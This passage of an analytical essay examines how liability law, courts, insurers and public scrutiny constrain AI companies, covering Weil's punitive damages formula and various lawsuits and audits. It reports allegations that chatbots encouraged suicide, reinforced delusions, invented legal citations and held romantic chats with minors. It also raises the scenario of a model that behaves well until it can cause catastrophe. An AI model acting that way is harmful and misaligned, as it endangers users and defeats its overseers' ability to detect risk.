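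The calculation also has to account for how likely the near miss was. If a hypothetical model has a one in ten million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 million. If a related near miss has a 1% chance of happening, a company that had to pay $1 million only when it occurred would expect to pay $10,000. Punitive damages for the near miss would have to be $100 million for the company to expect to pay the full $1 million.

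Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes that nobody could compensate. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total harm the company could be expected to cause and pay for. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if halving the risk of that injury also halves the catastrophic risk. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all the harms courts can compensate.

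In the invented case, N is $1 million. If the near miss would injure one person at a cost of $5 million, the plaintiff's loss, C<sub>P</sub>, is $5 million, and C<sub>T</sub> is 1% of that, or $50,000. C<sub>P</sub> is therefore 100 times C<sub>T</sub>, and the formula gives $100 million if E<sub>P</sub> equals E<sub>A</sub>.

Weil's calculation for the drug trial omits this adjustment. It divides the $2 billion among the victims as if the deception had been certain to happen. If the deception had only a 10% chance of happening, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Charging for the whole risk would require $20 billion in damages, which might bankrupt the company.

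American law would have to change before courts could award such sums. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI accident could seldom prove. Legislators could drop that requirement, but they couldn't override the constitutional limit on the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be acceptable. Weil's drug trial victims would receive 200 times their compensation.

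### Who sets the probabilities

Weil's plan requires a jury to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. If jurors in the invented case estimated the probability at one in a million instead of one in ten million, the damages would rise from $100 million to $1 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects courts' estimates to be erratic and suspects that companies might see strong legal teams as a less risky investment than safety.

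Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on an estimate of how large the risk is, even if nobody states one. A regulator has to make that estimate before anything goes wrong, while a jury can hear experts explain how a particular system failed. He also told AXRP that juries needn't be accurate in each case, because companies respond to what they expect to pay, so errors in both directions should cancel out.

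Random errors in jury awards don't cancel out if the company can't pay the larger awards. Suppose the correct award is $1 billion, the company is worth $1 billion, and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $2 billion. The awards average $1 billion, but the company can't pay more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only $500 million on average. Random errors would therefore weaken deterrence, although insurance could reduce the problem.

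### Near misses that never come

Weil accepts that a catastrophe may happen without any earlier accident for a court to punish. He calculates that punitive damages could account for harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, but only ten times that loss if there were ten. He estimates the largest insurable loss at around $10 billion, which would put the limits at $10 trillion and $100 billion.

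Weil thinks near misses probably won't be too rare, but he would consider requiring official approval before release, as the FDA does for medicines, if evidence suggested otherwise. Compulsory insurance would also help, since the insurer would charge for the risk before any accident. The worst case is a system that behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage. Such a system might produce few near misses because it is more dangerous than the others.

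A company might also prevent near misses without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil designed the formula to make this unprofitable. If the company in the invented case halved the chance of the near miss to 0.5% but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, the damages would double to $200 million, so it would still expect to pay $1 million. If it halved the catastrophic risk instead, the damages would fall to $50 million. The formula also gives more weight to accidents whose prevention would make a catastrophe less likely.

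This approach has limits. A company that cut the chance of a near miss to one in 100,000 would face $100 billion in damages if one occurred, and few companies could pay that. Weil acknowledges that a company that eliminated near misses would pay no punitive damages, so his plan works best when a company can make near misses less common but can't eliminate them.

### Charging for the risk in advance

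Trout would avoid these lawsuits by charging developers a fee for each large training run. The government would promise to cover catastrophic losses and base the fee on the risk, which it would estimate by surveying experts, including the developers.

Developers would want to understate the danger, so Trout proposes a survey method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who believes that most others are honest will do best by being honest too, but Trout accepts that the method needs more testing. Trout would also ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and would spend some of the revenue on safety research. The fees could discourage risky training even if the government could never pay for the worst outcomes.

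Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, in which AI companies would together cover damages that one of them couldn't pay. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, set by a formula based on factors such as computing power and AI revenue. This would increase the money available to victims and give each company a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. It still wouldn't fully cover a catastrophe whose damages exceeded the resources of the whole industry.

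### Whether regulation should come first

Van der Merwe and colleagues would give liability a smaller role than Weil does. They think legislators should probably prefer regulation if forced to choose. They see tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, as a way to "fill the gap" until there is effective regulation and to support it afterwards. One reason is that some harms, such as election interference, don't produce an injured person with a claim. Another is that the companies quickest to release dangerous models may be those that underrate their own risks, so liability may deter them least. Weil's answer to this second problem is compulsory insurance, because an insurer would be more cautious than the developer.

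Weil's main objection to their view is that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe, so regulators can't write rules that would achieve it. Rules are good at spreading precautions that already exist, but a company that must pay for any harm it causes has a reason to look for new ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability encourages companies to do more than regulation requires, but they worry that it could discourage useful innovation, because an AI company captures only part of the benefit its products bring to society. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly rather than excuse the company from paying for harm.

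Liability may also discourage companies from studying their own products, because an internal report describing a danger could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Ramakrishnan argues that fear of lawsuits gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to do both.

Strict liability reduces this problem for ordinary compensation, since the company pays regardless of what it knew. But Weil's proposed punitive damages bring it back. He wants juries to base N on what the company knew or reasonably should have known at the time, so an internal report with a high estimate of the risk could cost the company a lot of money. The "should have known" standard limits the benefit of ignorance, but outsiders would find it hard to prove what an investigation would have found.

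A legal duty to document risks would help. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) recommends comprehensive safety documentation, drawing on practice in nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity. Liability works better when a regulator has already made companies gather the evidence, which is a good reason to prefer van der Merwe and colleagues' combination of regulation and liability.

Weil himself sees several gaps that other policies would have to fill. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he notes that AI development might move to countries with weaker rules, and that courts may struggle to collect money from a developer with no assets where the injury happened. Liability also has little effect on governments, because they often have legal immunity and their officials care more about politics than damages.

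### Whether liability changes products

The best evidence about how liability affects products comes from other industries. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers' liability costs with their spending on research. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. For the average company in their sample, liability raised the share of revenue spent on research and development by about 15%. Companies were probably redesigning products to avoid claims, though research spending doesn't show whether the products became safer.

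A study of medical implants by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo shows how liability can discourage innovation. Around 1990, Vitek, a small company, went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied a cheap raw material for the implants. DuPont won most of the cases but spent heavily on them. It and other large suppliers stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants then fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices. Patenting by inventors of the materials did not fall significantly. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials more protection from lawsuits.

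Something similar could happen with AI. A start-up that sells a triage agent may have few assets, so injured patients would sue the company that supplied its underlying model. If little of that company's revenue came from medicine, it might stop supplying medical start-ups. This would constrain AI a great deal, but it would remove useful products along with dangerous ones. The comparison isn't exact, because a model developer has far more influence over how a triage agent behaves than DuPont had over the design of a jaw implant.

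Neither study measures the effect of liability on AI. Together they suggest that liability can change what companies build, and that the size of the expected costs and who pays them help determine whether companies make a safer product or don't make one at all.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers could turn the distant prospect of a lawsuit into a yearly premium for companies. So far they have been wary of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, also prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

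Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. If thousands of businesses use the same model, a single fault could injure customers of all of them. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. Even the leading developers have had limited cover. The newspaper reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure.

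Some insurers sell policies made for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced one that can pay legal costs and damages if a tool's performance falls far below its initial level. Armilla assesses the tool before insuring it, so the policy comes close to meeting Shavell's condition that the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. But the error rate of a customer service chatbot is much easier to measure than the chance that a frontier model will help someone build a weapon. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the most extreme risks may be impossible to insure, and that some scholars think people overstate how closely insurers monitor their customers.

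The effect of an exclusion depends on who loses the cover. A wealthy hospital might stop using the triage agent rather than risk paying for its mistakes, while a start-up with few assets might carry on uninsured because it has little to lose. Under Weil's compulsory scheme, the start-up could not release its product until it found an insurer or enough capital of its own. If insurers refused to cover a kind of AI, they would in effect ban it for companies without that capital.

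Geistfeld argues that strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect because it affects the cost of insuring against injury. Companies will pass at least part of the premiums on to customers.

### The law in Europe and the United States

European Union member states must put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market after that date. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, so injured people won't have to argue that it is one, as Americans do. Claims can cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files.

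The family of the man with chest pain would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a link between the two, but not carelessness. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and presume that the agent was defective if the manufacturer refused. If the technology was so complex that proving a defect or a causal link was excessively difficult, the family would need to show only that it was likely. The manufacturer could then try to prove otherwise. It could also be responsible for defects that appeared after the sale, if they came from an update, or the lack of a security update, that was under its control.

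The directive is less strict than Weil's proposal. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability if the most advanced scientific knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Some of the most worrying AI failures could fall under that defence, because nobody will have seen them before. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it won't help someone whose job application an AI system unfairly rejected.

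A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for cases based on fault, would have made some of those claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of discrimination by AI therefore still depend mainly on national rules about fault and on equality law.

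In the United States, most liability rules come from state courts and can vary by state. Ramakrishnan reports that state and federal legislators have begun to consider and pass laws that change developers' liability, mostly in response to harms such as suicides linked to chatbots. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products under federal law. The bill would let injured people sue a developer over a defective design or inadequate warnings, and the developer couldn't use its terms of service to take away that right. A company that deployed the system could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

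In 2025, Rhode Island legislators considered a bill closer to Weil's view. It would have made developers of some advanced models liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using them, without proof that the developer had been careless. When Congress was considering a federal moratorium on state AI rules, Weil (2025) warned in *The case for AI liability* that the moratorium would replace such efforts with a "regulatory vacuum".

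California has made a narrower change. Since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the injury, or that nobody could have foreseen it.

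## Courts: what lawsuits and orders have changed

A company that disputes what it owes under liability rules can refuse to pay until a court orders it to. But courts do more than award damages, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

Courts can affect a product long before a ruling because they can demand a company's records. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The order changed how ChatGPT handled the data of users who had no part in the lawsuit, before any ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. The court later told it to give the newspaper's lawyers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

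Most lawsuits never produce a finding about what happened. A complaint contains only allegations, and a judge who lets it proceed decides that they could support a claim if true. A settlement usually ends the case without an admission, and a higher court may overturn a verdict.

### Two welfare systems that governments gave up

The clearest case of a court stopping an automated system comes from the Netherlands. The Dutch government used a program called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for welfare and tax fraud. SyRI linked public bodies' records on matters such as work, benefits, debts and housing to flag people for investigation. The government used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods and would not disclose how it calculated risk. Several civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV sued.

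On 5 February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the government had good reason to fight fraud, but they could not check how SyRI worked, and the people it flagged could not see the calculation they needed to challenge. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

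The court caused that change, but it was modest. Only a handful of cities had tried SyRI, and Rotterdam had already abandoned its project in 2019. The judges objected to the SyRI law, not to algorithmic fraud detection in general. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing and analysing data, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with much simpler technology. Its central calculation was a division, so it was not AI in any useful sense. From 2015, the government took a benefit recipient's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed unemployment benefit for the other six, the system would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those on benefit, and demand money back. The recipient then had to disprove the debt, sometimes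 with years-old payslips.

The government wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Members of an administrative tribunal had found as early as 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed those decisions nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish the decisions, so few other recipients could use them.

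Two women then brought test cases in the Federal Court. In response, the government asked its Solicitor-General for advice and learned in September 2019 that the scheme was unlawful. On 19 November it stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later, with the government's agreement, the court declared that the debt of one of the women, Deanna Amato, was unlawful. The government promised refunds in May 2020. A class action added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

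The government gave up Robodebt before a judge could end it. But it had ignored the tribunal for two years, and it changed course only when it had to defend the scheme before a court whose ruling would have applied to everyone. The lawsuits were very probably decisive, even though they came after more than four years of unlawful debts.

### What chatbot companies changed after being sued

Lawsuits against chatbot companies have coincided with large changes to their products, but the courts' role in those changes is harder to establish. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a platform where users role-play with bots modelled on fictional characters, and its partner, Google. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after becoming attached to one of the bots.

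Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected what its bots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as protected speech at that stage, and allowed Garcia to argue that the app was a defective product. Some later accounts overstate this ruling. For example, Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026) presents it as rejecting the idea that chatbot output is speech "at all". Conway left that question open, and she made no finding that the bot contributed to Setzer's death.

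No jury will decide those questions in Garcia's case. According to The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*, Character.AI and Google settled her suit and another over the death of a 13-year-old in Colorado, on undisclosed terms and without admitting liability. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications*, counts only one settled case, so the number of settlements is uncertain.

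Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, before it settled with Garcia. This is one of the biggest restrictions any chatbot company has placed on its own product, because it removed the platform's main use for everyone the company can identify as a minor. No judge ordered the ban, though Conway's ruling had made a trial more likely, which must have worried the company. But bereaved parents had also testified to a Senate committee that September, legislators were proposing restrictions, and Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban directly, and they also helped produce the publicity and political pressure that contributed to it.

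The suits against OpenAI began to attract wide attention in August 2025, when Matt and Maria Raine sued over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated his self-destructive thoughts and encouraged his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his misuse of the product. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports the company's claims that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. A plaintiff could cite that admission to argue that OpenAI knew of a defect, though it doesn't show that the defect caused a particular death.

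Other plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut, and that it helped the accused gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University. San Francisco's Superior Court is coordinating many of the cases under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, expected three more suits it filed in October to join the coordinated cases. One concerns a 15-year-old's suicide, and the other two concern adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

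A suit that Bowen Wan's parents filed on 27 October shows how difficult it can be to prove causation even with a full transcript. Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026. Her parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to come off her medication without a doctor's approval, and then dismissed her symptoms. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy and found little of the drug in her blood. These findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death, as IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (2026) notes. She was using GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT the day after she is thought to have died. OpenAI had announced the removal two weeks earlier, so her death can't have prompted it.

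OpenAI added parental controls and assembled a panel of health experts after the first lawsuits. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around subjects such as suicide. The timing suggests that litigation had some influence, but OpenAI was also under pressure from the press and legislators. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

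Google made a change in November 2026 that had an even weaker connection to the courts. *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (Love, 2026) describes a suit by North Carolina parents whose 13-year-old daughter had discussed suicide with Google's AI on a school laptop. That same week, amid complaints from parents and schools, Google turned off its AI tools and search engine by default for school pupils. Schools that want the search engine back have to accept its AI features.

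No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a verdict by early November 2026, so both the families' allegations and the companies' denials remain untested.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

State governments have also begun to sue chatbot companies. Kentucky sued Character.AI in early 2026, and Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI in June. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and coaches users to harm themselves or others, and that OpenAI misleads the public about its safety testing. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. According to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*, all the incidents in the complaints may predate ChatGPT for Teens, though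 the states doubt that the current version is safer.

The states rely mainly on consumer protection law, which may be easier to use than the law on injuries. A family has to connect a conversation to a death, while a state can try to show that OpenAI made misleading safety claims to the public, and it may collect a penalty for each violation. The states also claim that OpenAI created a "public nuisance", a legal term for conduct that endangers a community's health or safety, such as polluting a river.

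Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'* reports that the states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, unless it can show that those models are aligned with human values. Judges have little experience setting limits on development. A state court would have to decide what counts as self-improvement and what would prove alignment, which researchers dispute. The states are much more likely to win penalties or changes to ChatGPT than this ban.

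### Why the social media cases targeted design

The closest precedent for the chatbot cases comes from social media. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in how they designed Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used both compulsively as a child. Half of the award was compensation and half was punitive damages, with Meta owing 70% of the total and Google the rest. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial.

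Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers avoided arguing about what she saw on the apps. They attacked features the companies had built, such as infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes internal documents that the jury saw, including one in which a Meta employee wrote, "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens."

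Harm from a feed is hard to attribute, and the companies used this in their defense. They pointed to evidence of abuse in the woman's home and noted that her own therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. But the jury only had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor", not whether the apps were the only cause. After five weeks of testimony, it decided that her use was a substantial factor.

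Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial in June. She had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, and she held that Section 230 does not cover design choices, according to Telegraph India's *US judge denies Meta, YouTube bid for new trial*. Both companies said they would appeal.

This strategy may work only partly against chatbots. Section 230 looks like a weaker defence for a chatbot's maker, because it concerns what users post and the maker generates the text itself. But a judge could hardly tell jurors to ignore what ChatGPT wrote to a suicidal teenager when the complaint centres on those words. The First Amendment is therefore likely to matter more in chatbot cases than it did in Los Angeles. Lawyers can still point to design choices, such as making a bot sound human or training it to agree with its users.

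The second Los Angeles test trial ended during jury selection because Meta and then Snap settled with the two teenagers who had sued. TikTok and YouTube had already settled. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Jones, 2026) reports that the next test trials should begin in March 2027. More than 3,300 similar cases are pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court, according to Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case*. So far, only one young person in the Los Angeles litigation has taken a claim to a verdict.

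### What Meta agreed to that a judge refused to order

New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta led a judge to order changes to the company's products. In March 2026, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were also a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. His five-year order limits how long teenagers in the state can use Facebook and Instagram and when the apps can send them notifications.

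Biedscheid's order also requires Meta to prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualised interactions with minors in New Mexico. Public scrutiny again came before the court order. Meta's internal rules had allowed its bots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and the company removed that passage after Reuters asked about it in 2025. Meta could have quietly reversed that change, but it now has a duty that a court can enforce.

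Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay. He thought such an order could violate the First Amendment and Section 230, as KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* explains. He had ruled that Section 230 did not protect Meta from liability, but he accepted that it limited what he could order the company to do. He also found that a 1998 law on children's privacy prevented him from ordering stricter age checks, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, and the state's attorney general expects the appeal to take months or years.

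Later that month, while on trial in Oakland, California, against 29 states, Meta agreed to some measures that Biedscheid would not order. NHPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. They will be able to choose a feed not personalised by an algorithm. An independent auditor will have wide access to Meta's information and can speak directly to the states' attorneys general. The deal still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it.

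A company can agree to terms that a court might have no power to impose, and the trial gave Meta strong reasons to do so. The day before the settlement, the head of Instagram had testified about "Take a Break", a feature Meta had promoted as a safety measure. An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg was likely to testify next. No judge ruled on the states' claims, but Meta very probably would not have accepted these terms without a trial.

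The settlement also gives Meta an interest in restraining its competitors. Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* (2026) values the deal at up to $18 billion, but Meta owes $5.3 billion of that only if TikTok and YouTube make comparable payments and TikTok, YouTube and Snap all adopt similar limits. Florida and New Mexico stayed out of the deal. *Fla. Court Says Meta Can't Dodge Child Safety Suit* (Bolado, 2026) reports that in November a Florida appeals court let the state's own suit against Meta continue.

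### Court awards compared with Meta's income

Meta made a profit of $60 billion on revenue of roughly $200 billion in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta hit with $25-billion penalty for misleading Facebook users about data privacy* (2026). The $25 billion penalty in that report comes from a separate New Mexico privacy case, which Meta also plans to appeal.

| What Meta owes | Amount | Share of 2025 revenue | Time needed to earn it as profit |
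|---|---|---|---|
| Its part of the Los Angeles verdict | $4.2 million | 0.002% | 37 minutes |
| The two New Mexico child safety awards | $942 million | 0.5% | 6 days |
| The unconditional part of the states' settlement, paid over ten years | $12.7 billion | 6.4% | 11 weeks |
| The New Mexico privacy penalty | $25 billion | 12.5% | 5 months |

Google's share of the Los Angeles verdict was $1.8 million, which its parent company, Alphabet, takes in as revenue in less than three minutes.

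Meta can earn back the award in 37 minutes, so the award alone won't deter it, but the verdict also affects what thousands of other plaintiffs can expect. If each of the 3,300 cases in California's state courts produced another $6 million, several companies would together owe almost $20 billion. Many of those cases would probably fail or settle for less, but a company deciding whether to redesign its app still has to consider that total rather than one award.

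Legal expenses of about $10 billion, linked to the August settlement, helped cut Meta's third-quarter operating income by 37% from a year earlier. But an analyst quoted in Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) thought even the privacy penalty was unlikely to affect Meta's valuation significantly. The judge in that case had calculated that state law justified more than $219 billion, then reduced the amount, so the outcome depended heavily on one person's discretion.

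### Whether copyright suits changed how companies train AI

Copyright suits come closer to limiting development than injury suits do, because they concern the books, pictures and articles that companies use to train models. The largest payment disclosed so far in such a case is $1.5 billion, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which a group of authors brought in August 2024.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in a case against Anthropic that training a model on books was fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. But he held that Anthropic had no right to download more than seven million pirated copies and keep them in a permanent library. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, or $360 million to $72 billion for the roughly 480,000 works involved. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per work.

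The $1.5 billion settlement was a serious sum for Anthropic, more than a tenth of the $13 billion it had just raised from investors. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to delete or retrain any model. It had already begun buying and scanning printed books before the lawsuit. The settlement therefore made Anthropic pay for past piracy, while under Alsup's ruling other companies could train on a book if they bought one copy, which might cost a few dollars.

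Other judges have been less sympathetic to AI companies. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but only because the 13 authors who sued had made the wrong arguments. He thought training on books without permission would often be unlawful, because a model could flood the market with competing works. If higher courts adopt his reasoning, companies will have to negotiate licences or leave many books out of their training data.

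The cost of a lawsuit can also remove a product before a court decides whether its maker broke the law. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used its legal summaries to build an AI search tool for lawyers. Ross shut down in early 2021 and blamed the cost of the case. Four years later, in February 2025, a judge ruled that Ross's copying was not fair use.

In Europe, courts have disagreed about whether a model can contain illegal copies. A Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine German songs, and that this infringed copyright. An order based on that reasoning could require changes to a model. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image generator did not store copies of Getty Images' photographs. Getty had already dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training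 took place in Britain. A developer can therefore avoid some copyright claims by choosing where to train.

These rulings changed what some companies pay for their data and where they get it, but none stopped a large AI company from training models.

### Fines for citing cases that don't exist

Courts have the most direct control over lawyers, who appear before them and need their permission to practise. Yet penalties have done little to stop lawyers from citing cases made up by AI. In June 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for submitting a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. The case made news around the world, and few litigators could have missed it.

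Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of rulings that deal with such invented material. By the end of 2025, it held more than 700 rulings from many countries. A large share involved people representing themselves, who may never have heard of *Mata*, but hundreds of the offenders were lawyers.

A rough calculation helps explain why. Suppose a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour needs two hours to check the citations in a brief, so checking costs $600. If one unchecked brief in 50 contains an invented case, and judges notice and fine half of those, the chance of a fine is 1%, and a $5,000 fine has an expected cost of $50. Damage to the lawyer's reputation should raise the expected cost a good deal, but a hurried lawyer may not think about it.

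Some judges have concluded that fines are too weak to deter lawyers from submitting invented citations. In July 2025 Judge Anna Manasco, in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case over such citations and referred them to the state bar. She said that if fines and embarrassment worked, there would not be so many earlier cases to cite.

The count alone can't show that deterrence has failed, because lawyers' use of AI rose steeply over the same period. Each lawyer may have become more careful even as total mistakes grew. Invented citations are also unusually easy to catch, since the other side only has to look up the case. If a chatbot misstates what a real decision held, the error is much harder to spot, and a lawyer who relies on it is less likely to be fined.

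## Public scrutiny: audits, disclosure, reporting and protest

Judges learn about invented citations because the opposing lawyer has a reason to look them up. Few people outside an AI company can similarly check what its systems do. Public scrutiny depends on some people finding out anyway and others caring enough to act.

Scrutiny constrains a company when someone discovers a problem and connects it to the company, and the company stands to lose customers, staff, investors or political support as a result. Each step can fail. Suppose the hospital's triage agent ranks patients lower because of a stigmatising label in their records. If only the vendor can read the logs, nobody else may find out. If the hospital does find the pattern, the vendor and the company that built the underlying model can blame each other. Even a newspaper story that names the vendor will change little if the hospital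 can't easily switch to other software.

### What changed after an audit named three companies

In early 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii on portraits of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men.

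*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates on the test fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, with the largest gains for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. That pattern is hard to explain unless the audit influenced the companies.

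The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks. The auditors did not test either company the first time, so both may have been improving too. The named companies also knew which photographs the auditors used and could have tuned their products to similar photographs.

The audit changed the products but did not stop anyone from using them, and a more accurate product may be easier to sell. Larger restrictions came in June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, when IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition and Amazon suspended police use of its version. Critics could cite the audits by then, but the companies acted only after a mass movement against police abuses had formed.

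### One press release and 210 inspections

The best measurement of how publicity about one company affects others comes from workplace safety. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules. Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reports that OSHA issued them for fines of at least $40,000 and sent them to local media and trade publications.

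That threshold allowed a fair comparison. An employer fined $39,000 has probably done much the same as one fined $41,000, but only the second would get a press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this difference to study how press releases affected other workplaces. After a release, those workplaces complied with the rules substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

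The number is large because an inspection mainly affects one workplace, while many employers may read about a neighbour's fine. Even so, JLC's *Study* reports that nearby workplaces improved more than they would have if OSHA had inspected each one.

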